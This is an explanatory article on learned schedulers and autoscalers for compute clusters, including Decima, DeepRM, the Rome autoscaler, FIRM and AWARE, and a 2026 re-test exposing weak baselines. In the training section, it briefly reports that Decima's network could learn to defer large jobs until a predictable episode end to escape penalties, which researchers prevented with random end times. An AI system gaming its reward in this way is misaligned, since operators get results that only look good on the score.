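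Because Decima reuses the same small networks for every stage and job, it has 12,736 weights, compared with 89,451 in DeepRM. Decima takes less than 15 milliseconds on average to make a decision, and decisions are typically seconds apart.

### Training with jobs that keep arriving

Decima's reward is a penalty equal to the number of unfinished jobs multiplied by the time since the last action. The scheduler cannot change how fast jobs arrive, so, by the argument behind IBM's queueing formula, keeping the number of unfinished jobs low also shortens completion times.

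Continuous job arrivals made training difficult in two ways. First, a new network schedules so badly that jobs pile up, and it then spends its training time on a backlog that a reasonable scheduler would never face. Mao and colleagues therefore began with short runs and gradually lengthened them. Second, if the end of a run was predictable, the network could learn to put off large jobs until the run was over, when unfinished work no longer incurred a penalty. To prevent this, they ended each run at a random time.

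Random job arrivals also made training difficult, because a good decision followed by a burst of large jobs can score worse than a bad decision followed by a quiet spell. As with DeepRM, the researchers replayed the same arrivals in several runs and compared each run only with the others in its group, so any difference in score came from the scheduler's choices. At loads above 75%, this halved the average job completion time under the trained scheduler. The method requires a simulator, because real demand never repeats exactly.

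When trained only on batches of jobs that arrived together, Decima learned to leave the large jobs until last. When jobs arrived continuously, this policy kept large jobs waiting indefinitely, and above 65% load it did worse than a tuned scheduling rule.

### The 21% gain on a real cluster

Decima's main test ran on 25 rented worker machines with two executors each. In each of 100 experiments, 20 database queries arrived together, in combinations that had not appeared in Decima's training. The queries' average completion time was 21% shorter under Decima than under the best of seven scheduling rules.

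That rule was a demanding baseline because the researchers tuned it with hindsight, which an operator would not normally be able to do. It shared executors in proportion to each job's total work raised to some power. The researchers tried 41 powers in each experiment and kept the best, which was usually around −1. At that power, a job with twice the work gets half the executors.

In a second test, 1,000 jobs arrived one by one, about 45 seconds apart. Only the tuned rule and Decima could keep up, and Decima's average completion time was 29% shorter. Most of the gain came in busy periods, when Decima finished jobs up to twice as fast. It did this mainly by giving small jobs extra executors as long as the jobs could use them efficiently.

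Both tests used the same 22 standard queries as the training, so they give little evidence of how the scheduler would handle unfamiliar work. The researchers tested one kind of workload shift directly by training at some arrival rates and testing at an average of one job every 45 seconds.

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Tuned rule | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained at 45 seconds between jobs | 65.4 s |
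| Decima, trained at 75 seconds between jobs | 104.8 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture of rates | 82.3 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture and told the current rate | 76.6 s |

Training on a cluster where jobs arrived less often made Decima 15% slower than the rule. Training on a mixture of arrival rates restored its lead, but only to 10%, or 16% when the network was given the current rate. Operators therefore have to guess the range of future demand before training begins. Results varied widely between runs, by roughly 23 to 38 seconds around each average.

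### What a simulator can and cannot stand in for

Training in a simulator avoids the main drawback of live exploration, because a bad early policy delays only simulated jobs. A simulator can also estimate the result of any action, whereas an old controller's records show only the results of actions it took. These estimates are only as accurate as the simulator's model of the system.

Decima's designers modelled Spark in some detail, including the slower first tasks of each stage, the two to three seconds a new executor takes to start, and the slowdown of each task at very high parallelism. Simulated job times were within 5% of real ones on average when a job ran alone, and within 9% when jobs shared the cluster. The designers found that these effects changed the learned policy as well as the timings. Without the start-up delay, a policy trained in the simulator would move executors between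 jobs too often, much as policies based on IBM's queueing models did when those models ignored switching delays.

Public simulators like these leave out effects that Khilji and colleagues consider dominant in production. These include contention between programs that share a machine, the rare but very slow responses that matter most to users, very short bursts of demand and irregular scheduling delays. The 21% gain was measured on real machines, but a separate 32% gain over a planning rule, Graphene*, depends on the simulator's accuracy because the researchers replayed recorded jobs from Alibaba's production clusters in simulation, with up to 30,000 executors.

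Lechowicz, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters*, later trained Decima in the simulator and ran it on a real test cluster with 100 executors. Average job completion time was about 15% shorter than under the default settings of Spark and Kubernetes. They also found that the simulator's first-come, first-served rule performed worse than the real default because it gave single jobs too many executors and blocked the rest. A learned scheduler's lead over the baseline would therefore look larger in simulation than on the cluster.

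### Learned cluster scheduling in 2025 and 2026

Several recent hybrid systems use the neural network for less of the scheduling and leave the rest to rules or solvers. Lechowicz and colleagues kept Decima and added a rule that delays less important stages when generating the local electricity emits a lot of carbon. Stages that hold up the rest of a job still run. On the test cluster, this cut emissions by about a third compared with the default scheduler. The whole set of jobs took 1.3% longer, but the average job took 38% longer, which might be unacceptable to someone waiting for a single result.

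*Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing scheduler and learns only how to weight the scores it gives each server. A scheduler like that of Kubernetes first filters out servers that cannot run a program, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of scores, such as how full each server is or whether it already holds the necessary data. The learned weights can therefore lead to a poor choice of server, but never to one that the filter has excluded. The Huawei researchers point to safety concerns about letting a learned agent make all the decisions in production. In simulated clusters of 200 to 400 machines, larger than any used in training, the learned weights improved performance by 33% over fixed weights and by 12% over the best competing tuning method.

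*Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (Dongare, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes RLTune, a system that schedules the training of AI models on clusters with different kinds of graphics chips. A neural network decides which jobs go first, and a mathematical solver assigns them to machines. On records from Microsoft, Alibaba and a third cluster, RLTune cut queueing delay by up to 81% and completion time by up to 70%. The researchers also ran it on a small real cluster. When they tried to reuse learned schedulers from ordinary processor clusters, training failed to settle on a usable policy, which suggests that such policies closely fit the workloads they learned from.

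Other researchers still give the network the whole placement decision. *A Kubernetes custom scheduler based on reinforcement learning for compute-intensive pods* (2026) reports over 20% lower processor use when a learned scheduler concentrates heavy programs on fewer machines, so that operators can switch off the others. Kubernetes has a built-in scoring rule that favours full machines, which would be a more demanding baseline than the default. Scale is also a problem. Sheng, Wu and colleagues at Huawei Cloud note in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Virtual Machine Scheduling* (2025) that existing approaches to placing virtual machines (software copies of a computer that share real ones) handled ten or fewer physical machines. Their method handles 50, still a tiny fraction of a large data centre.

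Cloud companies are clearly interested in this research, since staff at Huawei and ByteDance have co-written some of it. ByteDance staff co-wrote *Towards VM Rescheduling Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers virtual machines that have already been placed and may need to move. But Khilji and colleagues report that reinforcement learning is not yet in production at scale for this kind of work, and Google chose readable code over a neural policy for its scheduler. Khilji and colleagues also re-tested DeepRM and Decima and could reproduce only a 3.0% lead for Decima over the strongest rule in its released code, which has increased doubts about the original evidence.

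## The 2026 re-test of three learned controllers

Production schedulers and autoscalers rarely use reinforcement learning. The usual explanation is that learned controllers cope badly with late measurements, shifts in demand and other programs competing for the same machines. In June 2026 Khilji and colleagues tested whether the published evidence supports this. They ran DeepRM, Decima and an autoscaler from a group in Rome beside the baselines in each controller's released code. They predicted that the learned controllers would come off worse under disturbed conditions, but mostly they did not. They traced many of these results to weak baselines and test settings, and concluded that the existing comparisons cannot show whether learning helps.

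### The Rome autoscaler

In *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning*, Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini (2019) present a controller that can add and remove containers (packaged copies of a program), as the HPA does, and also change each container's share of a processor. They built it into an extension of Docker Swarm, an alternative to Kubernetes, and tested it in simulation and on a prototype.

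*Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning* (Rossi, 2018) describes an early version. The state is the number of containers, their processor use and their processor share. With at most ten containers, and with processor use and share divided into steps of 10%, there are about 1,100 states. The controller can add or remove a container, raise or lower the share, or do nothing. A larger version can change the number of containers and the share at the same time, which gives nine actions and about 9,900 cells in the table of values.

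The learner minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. In the published version, the weights are 0.90 for a missed response-time target, 0.09 for the capacity in use and 0.01 for a reconfiguration, meaning any change to the containers. If each penalty ranges from 0 to 1, a service using 40% of its maximum capacity adds 0.036 to the sum at each step, and one missed target adds as much as 90 reconfigurations.

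Rossi tried several ways to learn the table. Q-learning corrects one cell after each decision. A model-based learner also estimates from experience how likely each next state is, *p*(*s*′), and recalculates the values from those estimates:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s*′) × (cost + γ × lowest Q in *s*′)

The formula uses the lowest next value because the values are costs. In the 2018 simulation, Q-learning missed a 50-millisecond target 19% to 28% of the time, while the model-based learner missed it 1.2% to 1.6% of the time. Rossi (2019), in *Self-Management of Containers Deployment in Geo-Distributed Environments*, gives 30% and 12% for two policies, presumably the same two learners running on the Docker Swarm prototype. The settings may have differed, but the gap between 1.6% and 12% is a reason to be cautious about results from the simulator alone.

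### Nine predictions, registered in advance

Khilji and colleagues tested each of the three systems under three kinds of disturbance, which gave nine predictions. Before running any test with a disturbance, they recorded each prediction in a timestamped document, along with its baseline, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test.

One disturbance delayed the controllers' readings by about ten seconds, a figure based on measured delays in Borg, Google's cluster manager. For Decima, the researchers set the delay on a separate scale, at 1.0, the top of the range for which its simulator is calibrated.

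Another was a heavy-tailed workload, in which a few jobs are far longer than the rest. The researchers drew service times from a Pareto distribution instead of an exponential one, which raised the share of jobs taking more than ten times the average from about one in 22,000 to about one in 160. For Decima, they shifted the mix of jobs towards the sizes in Alibaba's production records.

The last condition was corrupted input. For the two neural networks, the researchers changed each input slightly in the direction that most disturbs the network's choice. The Rome autoscaler uses a table, so they put some of its processor readings in the wrong 10% band. The baseline still received the true state, so the corruption affected only the learned controller, whereas delay and heavy tails affected both.

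In each condition, the learned controller and its baseline faced the same 30 simulated workloads or, for the Rome autoscaler, the same 30 stretches of one long workload. The researchers subtracted the learned controller's result from the baseline's, so a positive difference means the learned controller did better. They randomly flipped the signs of the 30 differences 100,000 times and counted how often this gave an average as large as the real one. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 37% chance of at least one false positive. To reduce this risk, the researchers used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on.

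They also checked whether they could reproduce the original results in undisturbed conditions. DeepRM passed, with a mean slowdown of 36.5 against 61.0 for the Tetris* rule. The Rome autoscaler came within 0.4% of all six published figures. They could not reproduce Decima's original results.

### Seven failures out of nine

The table shows the average difference between each learned controller and the baseline in its released code. The units differ by row, so values can be compared only within a row.

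| System and measure | Undisturbed | Delayed readings | Heavy-tailed work | Corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rome autoscaler, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, completion time | 3.0% ahead | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

A prediction succeeded only if the difference under disturbance was negative. Seven predictions failed, and the two that succeeded were about the Rome autoscaler, which was already behind its baseline before any disturbance. Corrupting the autoscaler's readings changed the difference by only about 5 units.

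The test therefore measured which controller performed better under a disturbance, although the hypothesis was about which controller's performance would drop more. A learned controller could lose most of a large lead and the prediction would still count as failed. DeepRM's lead shrank slightly when its inputs were corrupted, but the prediction about it counts as failed, as do the predictions for cases where the lead grew eightfold.

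The Decima result for heavy-tailed work is also fragile. Decima did better in only 16 of the 30 runs, and a few runs with very large gains account for most of the average gain. The corrected p-value is 0.033, but it rises to about 0.066 in a two-sided test.

Khilji and colleagues consider the count of seven uninformative because the comparisons behind it are unsound. They do not conclude that learned controllers are robust.

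### A baseline that collapsed under delay

The Rome autoscaler's simulator includes a simple threshold controller, which adds a container when processor use is high and removes one when it is low. It has no tolerance band and does not wait before scaling down. With a ten-second delay, it keeps adding containers for an overload it has already fixed. When low readings arrive, it removes containers until the service is overloaded again. The number of containers swung between its minimum and maximum, and demand repeatedly reached about three times what the running containers could handle.

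The researchers had planned a further comparison before any disturbed run. They wrote a controller to the HPA's specification, with a 50% target, the default tolerance band and the default wait before scaling down. They then ran the Rome autoscaler against it on the same workloads.

| Condition | Difference from threshold controller | Difference from HPA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
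| Ten-second delay | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed work | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Corrupted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned controller's advantage under delay fell from 965 cost units to 23, and the HPA equivalent had a lower cost in the other three conditions. The HPA equivalent held processor use near 50% despite the delay because one low reading cannot make it remove containers.

The researchers also tried eight combinations of target and waiting time. With delayed readings, the learned controller's largest advantage was 62 units, at a 40% target with the full wait. At targets of 60% and 70%, the HPA equivalent was cheaper even with the delay. The choice of baseline therefore mattered far more than its tuning.

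The table also shows that in undisturbed conditions, the simple threshold controller cost about 54 units less than the HPA equivalent, probably because the HPA equivalent keeps paid-for containers running while it waits. However, the HPA equivalent doesn't collapse when readings arrive late. The learner did worse than both baselines in normal conditions, and comparing it only with the threshold controller would have greatly overstated its advantage under delay.

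### DeepRM's test method and Decima's missing evidence

Most of DeepRM's lead under delay in the registered test came from how the researchers simulated the delay. A decision to start a particular job may no longer make sense by the time it takes effect. Under the registered method, the scheduler then did nothing, which happened to Tetris* in 68.6% of steps. When the researchers let the scheduler start the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's lead fell by about 63%, from 196 to roughly 72, though it was still ahead at every delay they tried.

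Decima's 21% gain over a rule tuned with hindsight came from a real cluster, but the released code contains only the simulator. The code also has no working version of Graphene*, one of the strongest baselines in the original simulations. The classical schedulers in its standard evaluation are a first-come, first-served rule and one that divides executors between jobs. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds and found that it beat the second rule, the stronger of the two, by 3.0%.

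This means that an outsider cannot check the 21% figure from what the original researchers released. It does not refute the figure, because the baseline and the environment both changed. Lechowicz and colleagues measured a 15% gain on another real cluster, which suggests that Decima has an advantage, though over an untuned baseline.

Khilji and colleagues also wrote a scheduler that starts with the job that has the least remaining work and accounts for dependencies between stages. They call it stronger than the released baseline, but Decima beat it in all four conditions, and by far wider margins. With heavy-tailed work, for example, Decima's margin was about 410,000 units, compared with 8,044 over the released baseline. If the units are the same, the added scheduler performed much worse than the released baseline, so beating it is weak evidence for Decima. Decima still needs to be compared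 with a well-tuned rule.

### Results that reverse with the test settings

The researchers repeated the tests with a range of disturbance sizes. They had committed in advance to reporting any reversal, including those that went against their own argument. Most results kept their direction. The exception was Decima with delayed readings, where the result depended on the delay tested. At a delay of 1.0, Decima beat the released baseline in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%, but at a delay of 0.25 the baseline was ahead in 24 of 30 runs (corrected p = 0.003). The researchers checked for a rounding error in the delay and found none.

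The Rome autoscaler's result depends on whether it keeps learning. The published controller updates its table while it runs. When the researchers froze the table, its cost in undisturbed conditions rose from 204 to 609, and under delay it went from beating the threshold controller by 965 units to trailing it by 234. They treated the frozen version as a failed reproduction and used the online one. The difference would still matter to an operator, since freezing a trained table is an obvious way to avoid exploration on paying customers.

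Corrupted inputs changed many decisions but hardly affected overall results. Corruption changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states and moved the Rome autoscaler's readings into the wrong band in 20.9% of steps. One possible reason is that many actions are almost equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm. The researchers tested this by retraining DeepRM with fewer visible jobs. With three jobs, corruption did no detectably greater harm than with ten, and with only one, the network did not learn to schedule competently. The researchers have no explanation for the result.

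### Fifteen hundred reconfigurations in one score

In undisturbed conditions, the Rome autoscaler made about 1,500 reconfigurations per workload window, while the threshold controller made 56. At a reconfiguration weight of 0.01, these add at most about 15 units and about half a unit to the total cost, so a reader can't tell from the total that one controller made 27 times as many changes. When the researchers raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold controller's lead grew from 99 to 487 units. It won at every weight they tried, so the weighting affected only the size of its lead.

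Each reconfiguration can harm customers directly, because changing a container's processor share makes the application unavailable for a time, according to Rossi's 2018 slides. The slides list reconfigurations separately from missed targets, at 34% to 47% for the model-based learner and 77% to 93% for the other two. The original researchers therefore knew about the reconfigurations, but the total cost barely reflects them.

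The weights are also hard to choose. Rossi's 2021 paper, *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment*, simulated a service with up to ten copies. Its cost function included only missed targets and capacity, so it did not penalize reconfigurations. The deep version replaced the table with a neural network.

| Weight on missed targets / capacity | Q-learning with a table | Deep Q-learning |
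|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 3.2% missed, 4.2 copies | 1.1% missed, 6.6 copies |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 13.3% missed, 5.1 copies | 39.2% missed, 3.6 copies |
| 0 / 1 | 42.3% missed, 3.9 copies | 88.5% missed, 1.6 copies |

Equal weights led the neural network to miss the target 39% of the time. If the capacity part runs from 0 to 1, each copy adds 0.05 to the penalty per step and each missed target adds 0.5. Removing three copies then lowers the penalty as much as missing the target in three steps out of ten raises it. Few operators would knowingly accept that exchange. With equal weights, the table-based learner missed more targets and used more copies than it did with all the weight on performance. Rossi attributes this to the learner constantly rescaling while it was still exploring.

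Khilji and colleagues argue that an SLO is a condition the service must meet, so it should not be one term in a weighted cost. They prefer to treat it as a hard limit and to report missed targets, reconfigurations, overload and the slowest response times separately. Google's error budget is one such limit. It permits a set rate of misses, whereas a weighted cost allows any number if the savings are large enough.

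### The argument about incentives

Khilji and colleagues blame the state of the evidence on publishing incentives, because reviewers reward gains on benchmarks and the easiest baseline to beat is the one already in the simulator. The 2019 Rome paper compared its learners with fixed deployments and with each other, but did not evaluate the threshold controller in its own simulator. Khilji and colleagues cite a similar pattern in recommender systems, where most published neural methods failed to beat properly tuned older ones.

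They say a valid test needs a shared physical testbed as well as simulation, because only real machines show how programs interfere with each other. The workloads should come from several production traces, and the baselines should include controllers that operators actually use, such as the standard Kubernetes autoscalers. Researchers should justify their baselines and disturbances before testing, release enough material for others to repeat the work, and be able to publish negative results.

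These requirements are sensible, but the re-test supports the claim about incentives only indirectly. Re-testing three systems from 2016 to 2019 can show that their evaluations had weak points, but not why, and the researchers offer no data on reviewing. Other reasons are plausible, since few universities have a production cluster, and the Rome group was extending Docker Swarm, for which the Kubernetes rule was not the native alternative. But the HPA formula fits on one line, so lack of access to a cluster does not explain why so few evaluations include it.

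### Limits of the re-test and later evidence

DeepRM and Decima come from overlapping groups of researchers, so the three systems are less varied than they look. The re-test team chose them because they are the most cited of their kind. The team reports that newer systems use the same kind of baseline, but it did not test any of them. DeepRM was never compared with a scheduler that operators use in production. The 30 windows for the Rome autoscaler are not fully independent because they are slices of one workload, though a check that allowed for this left the conclusions unchanged.

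All the tests ran in simulators that leave out interference between programs and irregular delays. Khilji and colleagues argue that their comparison holds despite these omissions because they only compare two controllers on the same workload. That is true of the simulated result, but the same controller might not be ahead on real machines, where interference could slow one more than the other. The work is a preprint, and the researchers whose systems it tests do not appear to have published a reply yet.

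In an independent benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the HPA formula was cheaper than every usable learned controller, which supports the emphasis on baselines. The researchers trained all the learners on one traffic pattern and then tested them on five others. PPO missed no targets on steady, cyclical or slowly rising traffic, but missed some during random bursts and about 19 during a sudden threefold spike. SAC missed fewer targets than PPO on the unpredictable patterns but ran more copies. The researchers call this extra expense a "transfer tax", which a fixed rule does not incur because it has no training.

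Their HPA, however, had no tolerance band and no wait before scaling down, the two features that kept the Vienna version stable. Their simulator also calculates processor use as a linear function of requests per copy, which suits a rule based only on processor use.

In *ScaleBench*, Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026) moved the comparison to a real Kubernetes cluster. Their platform installs each autoscaler inside the cluster and resets the application to one copy of each service before every run. The test application was a sample online shop with ten services, and its traffic was based on Wikipedia's.

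| Autoscaler | Requests slower than 500 milliseconds |
|---|---|
| HPA, 50% target | 1.00% |
| DAS, a rule that runs inside each copy | 4.50% |
| HPA, 80% target | 4.71% |
| PBScaler, a learned predictor with a search program | 29.50% |

PBScaler is a hybrid design, though it does not use reinforcement learning. It looks for the service causing a slowdown, then uses a predictor to search for a number of copies predicted to meet the target. In the test, it ran many copies without relieving the delays. The cluster had a single worker machine with four virtual processors, so the extra copies may have competed with one another. The result is a poor guide to how PBScaler performs elsewhere, because the test covered one application and one 36-minute traffic pattern, and Wang and colleagues had to repackage PBScaler and retrain its predictor. The HPA's figure rose almost fivefold when its target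 went from 50% to 80%, so a study can make this standard baseline look good or bad through its choice of target.

The Rome group has since narrowed the role of learning in its controllers. In *Dynamic Multi-metric Thresholds for Scaling Applications Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rossi, Cardellini and colleagues use an ordinary threshold rule to make scaling decisions and reinforcement learning to adjust the rule's thresholds for processor time and memory. They report benefits over existing policies in simulation and on a prototype.

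## AWARE: an autoscaler that starts from Kubernetes' own rules

Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023), from the University of Illinois and IBM Research, designed *AWARE* to make deep reinforcement learning safe enough for commercial clouds. Like IBM's hybrid RL of 2006, AWARE first trains its learner offline while another controller runs the service. Here Kubernetes' own threshold rules for autoscaling run the service, and the learner trains on the record of their decisions. The learner then takes control of the live service and keeps training, with the rules available as a fallback.

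AWARE adds these safeguards to an existing learned controller called FIRM. Before designing them, the researchers measured how much harm FIRM's learner does without them.

### FIRM, the learner inside AWARE

A web application often consists of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that call one another to answer each request. Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) tested their controller, *FIRM*, on four such applications with 15 to 41 microservices each. A request takes as long as the slowest chain of calls it has to wait for, and one slow program can delay the whole chain. Often it is slow because it competes with other programs on the same machine for memory bandwidth or cache. Processor use barely changes when this happens, so the HPA does not react.

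FIRM first looks for the program at fault. For each program in the slowest chain, a classifier uses two measures: how closely the program's delays follow those of the whole request, and how much longer its slowest 1% of responses take than a typical one. The program with the longest delay is often not the one at fault. In an application that imitates a social network, adding a second copy of the program with the longest typical delay did not help, but adding a copy of a faster program whose delays varied more did.

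A learner then sets limits on five resources for that program: processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk and network. It uses the DDPG algorithm, which trains two neural networks together, a critic that estimates the value function and an actor that chooses the limits. If the critic's estimate is slightly higher for 2.4 processor cores than for 2.3 in the current state, training raises the actor's output slightly. The actor can therefore produce any quantity directly, without comparing a list of options.

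To train FIRM, the researchers gave programs too few resources, which quickly exposed the learner to many bad situations. Its first policies could not fix the delays, and so many requests failed that the researchers cut the early runs short. FIRM did no better than Kubernetes' autoscaling for about the first 900 runs and took around 2,500 to clearly outperform it. After training FIRM on a ticket-booking application, the researchers tested it on the other three applications, using 15 servers. It missed response-time targets up to 16 times less often than Kubernetes' rules and lowered the requested processor limit by 29–62%.

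During these tests, the researchers caused a disturbance every three seconds on average, chosen at random from seven kinds. Five of the seven affected something other than demand or processor time, such as memory bandwidth or network delay. The result therefore combines the benefit of learning with that of measuring and controlling more resources than the HPA does.

### What the plain learner costs

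For AWARE, the researchers ran FIRM's learner on 16 kinds of cloud program, including image processing, text processing and file transfer, on a five-machine cluster. Demand for the programs came from two weeks of Microsoft Azure records. The learner controlled the number of copies of each program and the processor time and memory of each copy. It trained in episodes of 100 decisions. The table compares the learner's early results with those of Kubernetes' rules on the same demand.

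| Training episodes | SLO violations, relative to the rules | Processor use | Memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 times as many | 32.3% lower | 28.8% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 times as many | 42.9% lower | 30.5% lower |
| 201–300 | 12.7 times as many | 22.1% lower | 26.5% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 times as many | 10.0% lower | 7.8% lower |

The rules caused about five violations per 100 episodes, so the learner caused about 280 in its first 100. It also used its capacity less fully. Idle capacity normally reduces violations, but this learner gave programs too little at some moments and too much at others. Its reward overtook that of the rules only after about 400 episodes, which would take almost a week at the HPA's default pace of one decision every 15 seconds.

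A trained learner also performed worse when its workload changed. After the researchers moved it from the program it was trained on to each of the others, its reward fell by 45.6% on average. Retraining took around 230 episodes, or about four days at the same pace, even with transfer learning, in which the learner starts from its existing weights instead of random ones.

Smaller changes within one program had less effect. When the researchers gave file-handling programs larger files, the reward fell by 12.8% and retraining took about 70 episodes. When demand rose from low to high, the reward fell by 21.8% and retraining took 107 episodes. At the same pace, retraining after changes like these would take one to two days. If a service changed every week, retraining would take up roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time.

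### How the rules hand over control

AWARE moves each learner through four stages.

1. **The rules are in control.** The HPA sets the number of copies, and Kubernetes' Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA) sets the processor time and memory of each copy from its past use. AWARE records the states, actions and rewards, and the learner trains on this log. The learner's own choices never reach the service.
2. **The learner takes control.** This happens when the average recent reward reaches a first threshold. The learner then continues to train on the live service.
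3. **The learner stops training.** When the average reward reaches a second threshold and varies little enough, AWARE freezes the weights and applies the finished policy.
4. **Retraining starts if performance drops.** AWARE keeps monitoring the rewards and restarts training if the average falls too low or the variation grows too large.

By default, the learner keeps controlling the live service while it retrains. The operator of an important service can choose to return control to the HPA and VPA for that period. Google's cooling plants have a more cautious default, because control returns to the older system automatically after a violation.

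The thresholds depend on a reward that adds performance and efficiency together. For two resources, processor time and memory, it is

reward = α × 2 × SLO score + (1 − α) × (processor use + memory use)

The SLO score is 1 when the service meets its response-time target, and otherwise it is the target divided by the actual time. If α is 0.5, a service that meets its target with processor and memory each 30% used gets a reward of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. A service that takes twice its target time, with both resources 80% used, gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. A threshold on the average reward therefore treats the two services as equally good. A larger α gives the first service a higher reward, but someone has to choose its value. Khilji and colleagues' objection to treating an SLO as one term in a weighted sum applies here too.

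### Where to set the threshold

In the experiments, the rules earned a reward of about 130 per episode, so the researchers set the first threshold at 130. When they set it higher, the learner never took over. Lower thresholds made the learner take over sooner and worsened early performance. With a threshold of zero, AWARE behaved like the plain learner.

Qiu and colleagues say the threshold is meant to hand control to the learner once it is as good as the rules. But the rules make every decision during the first stage, so the rewards in the log come from their decisions. This would explain why a threshold above the rules' usual score is never reached. Reaching the threshold shows that the log contains reasonably good decisions, but not that the learner can match them. To test the learner itself, AWARE would need to give it control for short periods or run it in a simulator. Running it in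 shadow mode, where its choices are recorded but not applied, would reveal strange choices but not the rewards they would have produced.

The right threshold also differs between services, because the rules achieve higher rewards on some than on others. According to the researchers' slides, AWARE calculates the thresholds from targets that the user sets. Having to set thresholds by hand for each service was one of the main complaints about the HPA, and AWARE replaces part of that work with setting targets.

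### Errors on actions missing from the log

If the HPA always ran four copies at a certain level of demand, the critic will still estimate the value of running two, and that estimate may be far too high.

In live training, the learner corrects such an error when it tries two copies and gets a poor reward. In offline training, the error persists and spreads to earlier steps. DDPG's target for each record is the reward plus the discounted value of the action the actor would choose next, even if nobody ever took that action. AWARE uses a discount factor of 0.99, so if every step really earns 1.3, the value of continuing indefinitely is 1.3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 130. If the critic wrongly values an untried action at 140, the actor prefers it, and the target for the step before becomes 1.3 + 0.99 × 140 = 139.9 instead of 130. The target for the step before that is then about 9.8 too high, and the error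 continues back through the log.

IBM's hybrid RL was much less exposed to this problem, because its Sarsa rule took the next action from the log and its discount factor of 0.5 would have halved any error at each step.

AWARE limits the problem with another neural network, which learns to generate actions like those the rules took in similar states. During offline training, the critic compares only these generated actions, which keeps the learner from choosing an action that looks good only because it is untried. The method comes from earlier work on offline learning.

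This protection limits the learner, because it cannot improve much on the rules while staying close to their actions. The HPA's formula is also more rigid than the controllers in IBM's experiments, where competition between two trading sites varied the allocations. Offline training removes the worst early decisions, but most of AWARE's improvement over the rules therefore has to come after the handover, when the learner experiments on a live service with real customers.

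It also restricts the choice of algorithm. DDPG can learn from another controller's decisions, but PPO, which did best on cost in many of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, needs records of its own decisions. Qiu and colleagues suggest building a simulator from the log for such algorithms, which would again raise the question of the simulator's accuracy.

### A fingerprint for each workload

Two programs can show the same processor use, memory use and response time, yet one may slow down sharply when it loses memory while the other barely slows. A learner that has only the current readings cannot tell them apart, so it has to change its weights every time it moves from one to the other.

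AWARE gives the actor an extra input that describes the program. A separate network, called a meta-learner, processes the program's 20 highest-reward episodes so far, both forwards and backwards in time, and condenses them into this input, an embedding of 64 numbers. Including episodes with low rewards made the embedding worse, probably because they came from policies that were still close to random.

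The embedding reflects how the program's performance responds to more or fewer resources and how demand for the program varies over time. Programs that behave alike get similar embeddings. The researchers trained the meta-learner and one shared learner together on many programs, so the shared learner learned which actions suit which embeddings. For a new program, AWARE runs a few episodes, calculates the embedding and then adjusts only the shared learner.

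The meta-learner reduces retraining, but training it first took about 312 hours, or 13 days. An operator with a few stable services would gain little from it, whereas a cloud company with thousands of changing ones could spread that training time across them.

### Results and their baselines

The researchers repeated each test 100 times with randomly chosen applications. Each row of the table has its own baseline.

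| Situation | Baseline | AWARE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to a new application | FIRM's transfer learning | Adapts 5.5 times faster |
| Moving to a new application | Transfer learning with a demand forecast and a table of past performance as extra inputs | Adapts 4.6 times faster, with 7.1 times fewer SLO violations |
| Training from the start | The same learner without the rules | 16.9 times fewer SLO violations and 47.5% higher processor use |
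| Changes in demand or data size | The same learner without retraining | 3.1 times fewer SLO violations and 9.6% higher processor use |
| Changes in demand or data size | A learner already fully trained for the new conditions | Reward 3.6% lower |

If transfer learning takes 230 episodes, adapting 5.5 times faster takes about 42. At one decision every 15 seconds, that is less than 18 hours instead of four days. The comparison with the extra inputs shows that the gain did not come simply from giving the learner more information. The forecast and the table enlarged the state, giving the learner more to explore.

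The figure of 16.9 compares AWARE with the same learner trained without the rules, not with the rules alone. That learner is a weak baseline for anyone who already runs the HPA. FIRM's similar figure of 16 did compare a trained learner with Kubernetes' rules, but in a different experiment with deliberate disturbances.

The researchers also plotted the rules' results beside AWARE's, but they give no figure for the difference in violations. In the earlier measurements, if the rules' rate of five violations per 100 episodes held throughout, the plain learner averaged about 25 times as many over its first 400 episodes. Dividing 25 by AWARE's 16.9-fold reduction gives a rough estimate that AWARE missed targets about 1.5 times as often as the rules while it trained. The clusters, applications and training periods differed, so the true ratio could be well above or below this. But the estimate suggests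 that AWARE prevents most of the extra violations that learning causes, without necessarily beating the rules during training.

The evidence for an advantage after training is stronger. The researchers triggered retraining when reward fell by 5 points, which they equate to 2.6%. This implies that a fully trained learner earns about 190 per episode, compared with 130 for the rules. The baseline was reasonable for most of the tests, because they set the HPA's target for each application to the highest processor use at which it still met its SLO. The gain of almost half is large, but it is in the reward formula, and an operator would still need to know how much of it came from fuller machines and how much from faster responses.

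### Generated applications on eleven servers

The main evaluation did not use a production system, although the paper's full title refers to "Production Cloud Systems". The researchers built 1,000 artificial applications by joining pieces of the 16 kinds of program and ran them on a cluster of 11 servers. The demand patterns were real and the pieces resembled common industrial uses, but the applications had no customers.

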